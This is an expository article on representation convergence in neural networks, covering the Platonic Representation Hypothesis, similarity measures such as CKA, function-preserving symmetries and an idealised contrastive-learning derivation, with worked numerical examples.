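# Perfect representation convergence: theorems that capable models must learn the same representation, and their conditions

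## What it means for two models to have the same representation

Representation convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to learn similar internal descriptions, or representations, of the same inputs. A neural network is a program that converts an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, transforms that list step by step, and computes its output from the final list. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow more capable, their internal lists approach one shared form. Other researchers have proved that, under stated conditions, two separately trained models learn exactly the same representation, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. Whether every sufficiently capable model must learn that representation depends first on what "the same representation" means, and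 then on those conditions.

### Representations, losses and optima

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers from the layer before, using adjustable numbers called weights, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the representation at a given layer as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron, a unit that outputs a single number. The row for one input is a vector, which is that input's representation. In an example from Ramidi and Scharp's *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a language model might represent the word "cat" as (0.1, −0.4, 0.5, …). The vector for "kitten" would point in nearly the same direction and the vector for "truck" in a quite different one.

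These numbers come from training, which adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does its task. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) uses a typical loss, the squared distance between the network's output and the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. A global minimum is a setting of the weights for which no other setting gives a lower loss. The loss at a global minimum can be above zero. Ziyin and Chuang add random noise to the correct answers, and the lowest reachable loss equals the total variance of that noise. There can also be more than one global minimum, which causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

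Training examples are a sample of what a model might encounter, so Huh and colleagues distinguish the average loss on a dataset from the average loss over reality. The population optimum is the solution that minimises the second loss, which a model would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Exact convergence results usually describe this optimum or some other idealised minimum. Real training uses finite data and stops at some point, so even a correct theorem leaves a gap between its conclusion and any actual trained network.

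### Why the raw numbers do not match

If someone trains the same network twice on the same data, starting from different random weights, the seventeenth number in the first network's representation need not play the same role as the seventeenth in the second. Ramidi and Scharp give the example of "cat", whose vector would point in a different direction after each run while its relations to the other vectors stayed the same. They add that a simple transformation would link the two runs. For a modern network, such a transformation cannot be assumed and has to be proved or measured.

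*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) also gives an algebraic reason why models with the same outputs can have different representations. Let X be the table of representations at some layer, and let the next layer compute its output from the product XW, where W holds its weights. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, where A is any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can undo), the product is XAA⁻¹W = XW. The output is therefore the same for every input, and so is any loss that depends only on the output, but the representation has changed, possibly a great deal. Linear preceding layers can always produce XA. Nonlinear layers permit fewer such changes, though neurons can still be reordered in ordinary architectures.

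Two networks can compute exactly the same function through different representations. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) applies this to distillation, the practice of training a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". The paper calls it ill-posed to train the student with a loss that pulls its coordinates towards the teacher's. If some rotation of the representation leaves a network's function unchanged, such a loss gives different values to students that compute the same function.

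The usual remedy is to compare relations between inputs. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the kernel of a representation f is the table with entries

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle,$$

where the brackets denote the inner product: multiply matching coordinates and add up. The diagonal entries are squared lengths, and the squared distance between inputs i and j is K(xᵢ, xᵢ) + K(xⱼ, xⱼ) − 2K(xᵢ, xⱼ). Every distance and angle is therefore in the table. What drops out is the direction in which the whole cloud of points happens to face. Two representations of equal width have identical kernels precisely when a rotation or reflection carries one into the other.

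The kernel has one row and one column per input, regardless of the layer's width, so we can use it to compare very different models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) compares an image model whose vectors have 768 entries with a text model whose vectors have 384. Computing the image model's kernel on a set of images and the text model's kernel on their captions gives two tables of the same shape.

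### Grades of sameness

Whether two models have the same representation depends on which differences one ignores. Klabunde and colleagues list six families of transformations that researchers treat as harmless, from reordering the neurons up to any invertible linear map followed by a shift. The families that matter most for convergence theorems are described below.

| Allowed transformation | Distances | Angles | Nearest neighbours | Kernel |
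|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| The same, plus one overall rescaling | all multiplied by one factor | unchanged | unchanged | multiplied by one factor |
| Any invertible linear map | can change | can change | can change | can change |

Even equality up to rotation, the first row, is too loose in some settings. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations built so that an axis runs from "bright" to "dark", and rotating those would destroy their meaning. The axes of ordinary networks have no agreed meaning, so equality up to rotation is about the strictest standard we can reasonably ask for.

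Three points in the plane show the difference between the first row and the last. Let A = (1, 1), B = (2, 1) and C = (1, 3). Rotating the plane by 90 degrees moves them to (−1, 1), (−1, 2) and (−3, 1). Stretching the first axis tenfold instead moves them to (10, 1), (20, 1) and (10, 3).

| | Original | Rotated by 90° | First axis stretched tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨A, A⟩ | 2 | 2 | 101 |
| ⟨A, B⟩ | 3 | 3 | 201 |
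| ⟨A, C⟩ | 4 | 4 | 103 |
| ⟨B, B⟩ | 5 | 5 | 401 |
| ⟨B, C⟩ | 5 | 5 | 203 |
| ⟨C, C⟩ | 10 | 10 | 109 |
| Distance from A to B | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Distance from A to C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nearest point to A | B | B | C |

The rotation moved every point without changing any of the inner products. The stretch is an invertible linear map, since dividing the stretched coordinate by ten undoes it, but it changed A's nearest neighbour from B to C. If A were "cat", B "kitten" and C "truck", the stretched model would place "cat" closer to "truck" than to "kitten".

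Any invertible linear map consists of a rotation or reflection, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation or reflection. Counting representations as the same up to an invertible linear map is therefore looser than counting them as the same up to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling only because it also allows unequal stretching. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses this decomposition to show that a general linear map can change the ordering of distances, which rotation and uniform scaling preserve. The proof reduces the map to its stretch and constructs data on which unequal stretching changes the order.

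A weaker standard than equality up to rotation is that each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models. Equality up to a linear map does not guarantee this, as the stretched triangle shows. Two models can also have matching neighbours without being equal up to a linear map. For example, the points 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as 0, 1 and 10, but no linear map takes one set to the other.

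Researchers disagree about which grade fits neural networks. Kornblith and colleagues report that Raghu and others argued in 2017 for ignoring every invertible linear map, because the next layer can reverse it. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such maps affect training even when they don't affect the finished function. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and a stretch changes which directions those are. With the usual random starting weights, a fixed rotation of the activations does not change the distribution of training paths. They also observe that networks trained from different random starts have similar large directions of variation, which suggests that ignoring linear maps discards real information about scale. This seems a good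 reason to treat equality up to rotation and one rescaling as the default meaning of "the same", and equality up to a linear map as a weaker finding.

### The Platonic hypothesis and the stronger claim

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data such as images and text, are moving towards a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and they expect larger models and more varied data and tasks to drive the trend. They acknowledge that the models they measured have similar but not identical representations. Their language-to-vision score rises only to 0.16 out of a maximum of 1.

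The claim that sufficiently capable models *must* converge exactly is much stronger. Convergence must be exact, so a score of 0.99 falls short, just as 0.16 does. It must also be necessary, so a regularity that happens to hold among the models built so far is not enough. The second requirement matters because Huh and colleagues name AI researchers' shared preferences and hardware as possible contributors to the resemblance.

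Ramidi and Scharp accept the resemblance but reject the Platonic reading of it. They find a robust correspondence across text, images, sound and brain recordings, but they think inferring a fundamental level of reality from it is unjustified, since the common structure might come from the embedding algorithms, from human brains, or from conditions on Earth. Even people who work with the hypothesis haven't settled what it claims. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what object the representations converge to. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) paraphrases the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform" and remarks that this can be formalised in various ways; a theorem must specify the transform.

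### Perfect alignment and two similarity scores

Ziyin and Chuang supply a definition that fills the blank. Let h_A and h_B be the representations at some layer of networks A and B. The networks may receive different views of the same thing, so write x₁ᴬ and x₁ᴮ for the two views of a first item (a picture and its caption, say) and x₂ᴬ and x₂ᴮ for the two views of a second. The layers are perfectly aligned if

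$$c_0\, h_A(x_1^A)^{\top} h_A(x_2^A) \;=\; h_B(x_1^B)^{\top} h_B(x_2^B)$$

for every pair of items, with one positive constant c₀ throughout. In other words, the two kernels are equal up to a single scale factor. The order of words in the original definition would let c₀ vary with the inputs, but then almost any two networks would qualify, because some constant links any two nonzero numbers. Ziyin and Chuang describe their result as agreement up to a rotation and scaling, which requires the constant to be fixed.

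The definition concerns a pair of models, and Ziyin and Chuang point out that pairs can align perfectly without all models converging. Models A and B might align perfectly with each other, and C and D with each other, while the first two share nothing with the last two. There could be any number of such groups, each with its own representation, and a theorem about universal convergence has to rule this out.

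Trained networks never match perfectly, so experimenters need scores for partial agreement. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is the one closest to the definition above. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it for comparing networks. For kernels K and L computed on the same n inputs,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^{2}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^{2}}},\qquad \tilde K=HKH,\quad \tilde L=HLH.$$

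Here H is the matrix I − (1/n)11ᵀ, which subtracts averages and so removes the effect of shifting all the points together. The numerator multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and sums the results. Up to a constant factor, this sum is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. Dividing by the square roots gives the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as vectors. CKA equals 1 exactly when the centred tables are proportional. Perfect alignment therefore implies a CKA of 1, and a CKA of 1 implies perfect alignment on the tested inputs after shifting each representation to have mean zero.

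Huh and colleagues preferred mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input i, let S_A(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in the first representation and S_B(i) the corresponding set in the second. The score is

$$m_{\mathrm{NN}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k},$$

the average share of neighbours in common. They used k = 10 and, for the comparison of language with vision, 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, where two unrelated representations would score about 0.01 by chance. Their reason for the choice was that CKA counts every pair of inputs, including pairs whose exact similarity hardly matters; their example is an orange and Bill Gates. The price is that a perfect overlap establishes much less than a perfect CKA. The score ignores all distances beyond the k-th neighbour, and also the order of the neighbours within the set.

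For the rotated triangle, both scores equal 1. For the stretched triangle, the result depends on the score. CKA is 0.49, and the overlap with k = 1 is two thirds, because B and C keep their nearest neighbour and A doesn't. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method that finds the best-correlated combinations of coordinates, gives 1 because invertible linear maps don't change its score.

### Why a convergence claim must name its transformations

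*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that these scores measure different things and that the problem lies with claims that don't specify which one they mean. Its main target is a separate idea, that networks encode concepts as directions in space, but it extends the argument to the Platonic hypothesis. It holds that any claim about a representation must first specify the group of transformations that change only how the representation is described. Two representations are then equivalent if some transformation in the group turns one into the other. Huh and colleagues specified what to compare (the similarity structure on shared inputs) and how to compare it, but they did not specify the group. According to Yao and colleagues, whether the Platonic hypothesis is true depends on that choice.

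If the group contains only transformations that preserve absolute distance, convergence would require models with different widths, training objectives and tokenizers to agree on the exact distance between every pair of inputs. Yao and colleagues think they generally cannot. The hypothesis is true of practically any models on a small enough sample if the group instead contains every invertible linear map.

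Kornblith and colleagues prove the second point. Let X and Y be two representations of the same n inputs, each with width p, where p is at least n, and suppose that no row in either table is a linear combination of the others. Adding p − n suitable rows to X gives a square invertible matrix X′, and doing the same for Y gives Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′, so XA = Y. This holds wherever X and Y come from, even if X is the output of an excellent vision model and Y is a table of random numbers. Any score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps must give all such representations the same rating. Representations this wide are used in practice. One of Balestriero and LeCun's systems uses image features with 5,120 entries, five times the number of captioned images in the benchmark of Huh and colleagues.

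Linear equivalence can still be informative in a theorem, because the triviality comes from having fewer inputs than coordinates. If one matrix must work for every possible input, and the inputs far outnumber the coordinates, the matrix has far too few free entries to force a match. Experimenters can similarly guard against trivial matches by fitting the matrix on some inputs and testing it on others.

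Yao and colleagues add that the architecture may limit how small the group of transformations that count as preserving a representation can be. In the attention layers of a language model, each word-piece gets a "query" vector and a "key" vector, and in the basic design only the inner products between queries and keys affect the output. Any invertible change to the queries, with the compensating change to the keys, leaves the model's function intact. Angles among the keys therefore depend on the particular setting of the weights and can't support claims about the function. The same change doesn't affect the main vector that runs from layer to layer, so it gives no reason to doubt angles there. Yao and colleagues concede that the geometry of one trained network is a fact about that network, and say that attributing it to anything more general requires showing that it recurs across training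 runs.

Their complaint applies to the hypothesis when it is stated loosely, but less to particular measurements. An experimenter who reports CKA or neighbour overlap has in effect chosen to ignore differences in rotation and scale, whether or not the paper mentions a group of transformations. The result also depends on the inputs, because two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on another.

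### Four questions for a convergence theorem

Balestriero and LeCun's main theorem covers joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn to give matching representations to two inputs treated as views of the same thing. It doesn't cover JEPAs that use an extra learned component to predict one view's representation from the other's.

The same theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, and that each state appears as a distinct image and a distinct text. It also assumes that the same pairs of states count as matches for images and for texts, with the same frequencies.

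The theorems differ in what they count as the same representation. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the representations of any two models differ only by a single rotation. Other theorems allow any linear map between the representations, and as the triangle shows, such a map can change which inputs are alike.

Balestriero and LeCun attribute the agreement between representations to the training objective, assuming that its best solutions differ only by a rotation and that training finds one of them. In the simplified linear networks of Ziyin and Chuang, infinitely many global minima of the loss have different representations, so the agreement depends on which minimum the training algorithm selects. The corresponding proof does not cover a model trained with a different objective or algorithm, however capable the model is.

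## The argument that capability forces convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect more capable models to have more similar representations: they perform more tasks, they have more capacity, and training favours simple solutions. The paper offers these reasons as hypotheses, but if the inferences held strictly, capability alone would force convergence, without the assumptions about data and objectives that the theorems need.

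### Earlier versions of the idea

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) contrasts two extreme outcomes of training. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks with different starting weights, architectures or objectives all perform well but have incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, every successful network learns roughly the same representation. Huh and colleagues describe their hypothesis as the Anna Karenina scenario plus the claim that the shared representation is a statistical model of reality.

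Bansal and colleagues tested the two scenarios by stitching. They took the early layers of one trained network and the later layers of another, froze both, and trained one simple layer to connect them. If the combined network is about as accurate as the one that supplied the later layers, the two representations are interchangeable for that task. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, stitching networks that differed only in their random starting weights lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points at any layer. Accuracy was much lower when they stitched in an untrained network, so the connecting layer was not learning the task by itself.

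Stitching can succeed even when the kernels differ, because it allows a linear map between the two networks. Bansal and colleagues compared a network trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images with one that learned its representation without labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while stitching lowered accuracy by at most 3 points. They consider this a weakness of CKA, which counts features that the task never uses. Even so, the CKA values show that the kernels differ. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) also got high accuracy in small image networks by connecting a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the connecting layer finds some other representation that happens to work, instead of recovering the one that the receiving layers learned to use.

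Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the other forerunner, the contravariance principle, in 2024. According to this principle, a hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one for networks of a given size, so two networks that solve the hard task are more likely to resemble each other. They wanted to explain why networks trained on demanding tasks resemble brains. They stated the principle informally, without a mathematical measure of difficulty or of the number of solutions.

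### Three arguments and their premises

Huh and colleagues' multitask argument builds on the contravariance principle. The argument treats every training example and every task as a constraint on the representation. A new constraint can only remove candidates, so fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten of them, and two models that can do all thousand should be more alike. Huh and colleagues add that much of modern training is already multitask, because predicting the next word of arbitrary text exercises many skills. They restrict the argument to systems optimised for many tasks, and accept that a protein-structure predictor and a self-driving car may have little in common.

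The capacity argument rests on the assumption that a training objective has a globally best representation. Two small networks may both be unable to express it and may learn different approximations. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to be able to express the best representation and, given enough data and good optimisation, to get close to it. Large networks with different architectures would then converge to the same representation, as would networks with different objectives if those objectives have similar optima.

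Huh and colleagues introduce the simplicity argument to fill a gap they acknowledge in the other two arguments, which is that models can agree on all the training data and still have different internal representations. A billion-parameter model could learn a needlessly complicated one. The simplicity argument adds the premise that deep networks tend toward simple fits, and that larger networks do so more strongly. Part of this tendency is explicit, as when engineers add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the loss. Part of it seems to come from training even without a penalty. If only a few solutions are simple, large models should end up with similar representations.

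The multitask argument is right that the set of competent models shrinks as tasks accumulate, but the set can still contain infinitely many models. Additional tasks force convergence only if they distinguish between representations, and a task usually constrains a representation only through the outputs that the network computes from it. The capacity argument has the same problem. With squared error, for instance, the best output for each input is the average of the correct answers for that input, so the population optimum is a single input-output function, but networks with different internal representations may compute that function.

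### What identical outputs leave open

Two networks that compute the same function can still have different representations because, as Kornblith and colleagues point out, the next layer can undo any invertible change to a representation. In a network with two linear layers, an input x has the hidden representation W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with TW₁ and W₂ with W₂T⁻¹, for any invertible matrix T, preserves the output for every input, including inputs that never occurred in training. The kernel, which consists of the inner products between the representations of pairs of inputs, is sure to stay the same only if T is a rotation or reflection.

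For a concrete case, let

$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix},\quad T=\begin{bmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad T^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}1&-3\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The new layers are

$$TW_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_2T^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}1&-2\\1&-4\end{bmatrix}.$$

Three inputs then have these representations and outputs:

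| Input | Original representation | New representation | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| b = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| c = (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (2, 0) |

The kernels, with rows and columns in the order a, b, c, are

$$K_{\text{original}}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad K_{\text{new}}=\begin{bmatrix}1&3&4\\3&10&13\\4&13&17\end{bmatrix}.$$

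In the original network, a and b are at right angles. In the new one they are about 18 degrees apart, and a's nearest neighbour is b instead of c. The CKA between the two representations is 0.62, although the networks compute exactly the same function.

Training on more tasks does not force two networks to learn the same representation. A new task with a linear output adds a row to W₂, and multiplying that row by T⁻¹ gives the second network the same outputs as the first, however many tasks are added. More capacity doesn't force convergence either, because a network large enough to express the best function can express it with either representation. The exception is an objective that scores the representations themselves. For example, the idealised contrastive learner of Huh and colleagues learns by adjusting inner products between representations, so stretching them would change its loss.

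Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived a formula for every best solution of a two-layer linear network, without assumptions about the data or how training reaches the solution. Besides the freedom to choose T, the hidden layer can carry information about the input that the task doesn't need, provided the next layer cancels any interference. This leaves so much freedom that Braun and colleagues could choose weights that placed items in a hierarchy perfectly while the items' hidden representations traced the shape of an elephant.

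Their formula also gives the multitask argument some support. The hidden layer has to preserve every input direction that the outputs depend on. If the tasks together depend on every direction the inputs vary in, the hidden representations of any two best solutions differ only by a linear map. Enough tasks therefore force agreement in this simple setting, but only loose agreement, which leaves distances and neighbours undetermined.

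### Nonlinear networks and spare neurons

Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, and this rules out most choices of T. One common function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying T and then ReLU generally gives a different result from applying ReLU and then T, so the next layer can't simply undo the change.

Networks that compute the same function can still have different representations. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They proved that a broad class of changes that preserve the function can only rescale, duplicate or add hidden neurons, or reverse one of these steps. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Replacing a neuron with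 nine copies, each with a ninth of the outgoing weight, also preserves the output, but the kernel is a sum with one term per neuron, so it now counts that neuron nine times. A new neuron with outgoing weights of zero doesn't affect the output but still contributes to the kernel.

Contrary to the capacity argument, extra capacity can allow representations to differ more. A network wider than its function requires has room for duplicate or idle neurons, which a minimal network does not. Theiss and colleagues show that the range of kernels compatible with one function grows with this surplus. They built pairs of ReLU networks that computed exactly the same solution to XOR (report whether exactly one of two inputs is on) but had nearly uncorrelated kernels. Their construction does not show whether ordinary training would produce such pairs.

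An obvious repair is to assume that there are no redundant neurons. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) does this and proves a version of the contravariance principle. It measures a task's difficulty by the smallest number of nonlinear units that a given layer needs to bring the loss below a chosen level. Its main theorem applies to two networks whose representations at some late layer are equal up to a linear map. If the earlier layers are minimal, which roughly means that each unit computes something distinguishable from what the others compute, then the individual units in those layers match one to one across the two networks, except on a set of weight settings with zero volume. The proof works backwards from the late layer. Two different sets of minimal units almost never add up to the same function one layer later, so agreement at one layer forces agreement at the layer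 before it.

This theorem is in the spirit of the multitask argument, but it doesn't establish universal convergence. It assumes two networks that already agree at a late layer, as two solutions to the same task might. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish this from the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns networks trained on different tasks in the same world. The fact that the exceptional weight settings have zero volume also doesn't rule them out, because training doesn't pick weights uniformly at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason for training to favour these settings but leave the question open.

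The minimality assumption is the hardest to judge. Large networks have the most room for redundancy, but Yamins and Nayebi argue that they may use much of their width, since making language models bigger keeps lowering their loss. They suggest testing this by pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

Even where the theorem applies, matching units don't guarantee matching kernels. With ReLU, each matched unit can have its own scale. Yamins and Nayebi note that if the networks contain the same units in different numbers of copies, their kernels can differ arbitrarily.

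### Two networks that draw the same skull

The constructions so far start from one network and alter it on paper. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks found by different search processes. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running it on every pixel draws a picture of a skull.

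The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by selecting parents from 15 candidates in each generation. An evolutionary algorithm varied the network's weights and wiring. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layered architecture new random weights and used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, to train it to reproduce the skull. The pictures produced by the two networks look identical.

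The inputs are pixel positions, so the activity of each neuron in both networks can be viewed as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the face come from irregular patterns that become symmetrical only at the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied the weights one at a time, some weights in the evolved network widened the mouth or closed an eye, while those in the trained network distorted the picture in ways with no evident meaning. They call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation" because it computes a single regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and features that ought to vary separately change together.

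Neurons can look very different in two networks that differ only by a rotation, so pictures of the neurons alone would not settle whether the representations differ. Kumar and colleagues think a rotation is unlikely because the trained network contains fine-grained patterns that look little like the skull. They also plotted the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and changed the weights in random directions. The disorder remained in both tests. The principal components are good evidence because rotating a representation would leave their plots essentially unchanged, though comparing the kernels directly would be better.

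The comparison also counts against a strong form of the simplicity argument. After the conversion into layers, the evolved network contains only 24 distinct neuron patterns. The trained network had the same architecture, so it could have represented this tidier solution, but gradient descent found a different one. A defender of the argument could reply that training prefers another kind of simplicity, such as small weights, but would then have to say which kind and why it leads to a shared representation.

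It is unclear how far this comparison applies to large networks, because drawing one picture is a single, easy task, and the multitask argument predicts that easy tasks have many solutions. Kumar and colleagues raise the possibility that a network trained on trillions of skulls would discover symmetry, but leave the experiment to future work. The comparison also does not show that two networks trained by gradient descent would differ from each other. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the evolutionary algorithm also produced bloated networks when it had a fixed target picture and no human guidance, so they suspect that the open-ended search matters more than the choice of algorithm.

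Their evidence from language models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 gets such sums right, which they say could mean either that the procedures merged or that each one improved. These failures suggest that a single model can be internally disorganised, but they don't show two models with the same outputs and different internals. The skull is a much clearer example of that.

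### How training could choose among equivalent solutions

The T construction doesn't refute the simplicity argument, which already allows for many equivalent solutions. Bansal and colleagues interpret their stitching results this way. A network with more weights than it needs has a huge number of global minima, which could in principle work quite differently inside, but the ones that stochastic gradient descent reached could all be substituted for one another.

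Braun and colleagues prove that a preference of this kind can be enough. Among the best solutions of a two-layer linear network, those with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same kernel. In the 2-by-2 example, that sum is 6 for the original network and 33 for the one altered by T. Multiplying the original first layer by about 1.19 and dividing the second by the same number gives a solution with the minimum sum, about 5.66. Every other solution with that sum differs from this one only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer. A slight weight penalty would therefore rule out the altered network and fix the kernel.

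However, the answer depends on what one minimises. Braun and colleagues also consider solutions that minimise the squared hidden activations plus the squared second-layer weights. These also have a unique kernel, but it generally differs from that of the solutions with the smallest weights. For the three inputs above, a and b are at right angles in the smallest-weight solution and about 106 degrees apart in the smallest-activation one. Both solutions give the same outputs, and each is "simple" in a reasonable sense. Braun and colleagues show that the two coincide if the inputs are whitened.

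The difference matters when comparing images with text. The kernel of the network with the smallest weights reflects the statistics of the raw inputs as well as the task, so two such networks that learn the same answers, one from pictures and the other from captions, would usually have different kernels. The kernel of the network with the smallest activations depends only on the answers, provided that no input is a linear combination of the others. Whether simplicity produces agreement across kinds of data therefore depends on which kind of simplicity training favors.

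High capability alone does not supply that preference. Braun and colleagues find that in the linear networks, neither low error on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs restricts the representation to one that reflects the task. Robustness to noise in the weights does, and noise from training may have a similar effect. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which choosing the smallest norm again yields a unique kernel in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. This kernel weights each feature by its contribution to the function.

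A proof that capable models must converge would have to identify what training minimises among solutions with equal outputs, and show that its minimum has only one kernel, up to scale. It would also have to show that the algorithm reaches this minimum from ordinary starting weights, and that models with different architectures, data and objectives end up with the same kernel. Huh and colleagues also assume that the preference for simplicity strengthens with model size. The proof would have to quantify this effect, because the range of equivalent solutions also grows with size, and the preference would have to grow faster.

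## Contrastive learning in an idealised world

Contrastive learning is a common way to train networks without labels. Its loss depends on the inner products between representations, which rules out most of the changes to those representations that would leave an ordinary network's outputs intact. Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world in which this constraint is enough to give image models and text models the same kernel, up to a constant.

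### How contrastive learning works

A contrastive learner trains on pairs of inputs. A positive pair is two inputs that belong together, such as two crops of one photograph or two neighbouring frames of a video. A negative pair is two inputs drawn independently at random. The network f turns each input into a vector, and the pair's score is the inner product g(a, b) = ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩. Training raises the scores of positive pairs relative to those of negative pairs.

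InfoNCE, a widely used loss, makes this a multiple-choice problem. For each input, the learner gets the true partner and K random inputs. If the true partner scores s and the random inputs score r₁, …, r_K, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\frac{r_1-s}{\tau}+\dots+\exp\frac{r_K-s}{\tau}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner. The temperature τ controls how much a difference in scores affects it. If τ = 1, the partner scores 2 and each of three negatives scores 0, then the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. Raising the partner's score to 3 lowers the loss to 0.14. Giving every input the same vector would leave the fraction at 1/4, so the model has to give some inputs different vectors to improve.

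In the binary version of the loss, the model receives one pair at a time and estimates the probability that the pair is positive as 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The loss penalises wrong estimates.

### Why the best score is pointwise mutual information

Huh and colleagues model the world as a sequence of discrete events. A sensor always gives the same observation for the same event, and no two events share an observation. Two observations form a positive pair if they occur within a fixed time window of each other. Negative pairs combine observations from independently chosen times. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, and let P(a) be the overall frequency of a.

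Suppose that a share p of the pairs in the binary version are positive. The pair (a, b) then turns up as a positive with probability p P(a, b) and as a negative with probability (1 − p) P(a) P(b). The loss is lowest when the model's estimate equals the true proportion of positives, and since g is the logarithm of the model's odds, the best score is

$$g(a,b)=\log\frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}}_{\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)}+\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

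The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is zero if a and b co-occur as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

InfoNCE gives nearly the same answer. The probability that a candidate b is the partner of a is proportional to P(b | a)/P(b), so with τ = 1 the best score is PMI(a, b) + c(a). The term c(a) appears because adding the same number to every candidate's score leaves the fraction unchanged. But inner products and PMI are both symmetric in a and b, so c(a) must equal c(b) for every pair, which makes c a constant. Other temperatures multiply the PMI by τ.

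Since each event has exactly one image and one text, two images co-occur as often as their events do, and so do the two corresponding texts. The image model and the text model therefore have the same PMI table to learn, and neither needs training on image-caption pairs.

The constant may differ between the two models. Adding a constant to every entry of a kernel doesn't change any distance, because it cancels in K(a, a) + K(b, b) − 2K(a, b). If the models have the same temperature, their representations are therefore equal up to a rotation and a shift, and they are perfectly aligned once each has mean zero.

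### A world with two events

Let the events be rain and sun, equally common, with probabilities of 0.4 for a rain–rain pair, 0.4 for sun–sun, and 0.1 for each of the mixed orders. Chance would give every combination a probability of 0.25. The PMI is log(0.4/0.25) = 0.47 for equal events and log(0.1/0.25) = −0.92 for different ones:

$$K_{\mathrm{PMI}}=\begin{bmatrix}0.47&-0.92\\-0.92&0.47\end{bmatrix}.$$

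No pair of vectors has these inner products, because the four entries would have to add up to the squared length of f(rain) + f(sun), which can't be negative, and they add up to −0.89. Equivalently, the matrix has a negative eigenvalue, −0.45. Adding a constant C to every entry raises the sum by 4C, so suitable vectors exist once C is at least about 0.22.

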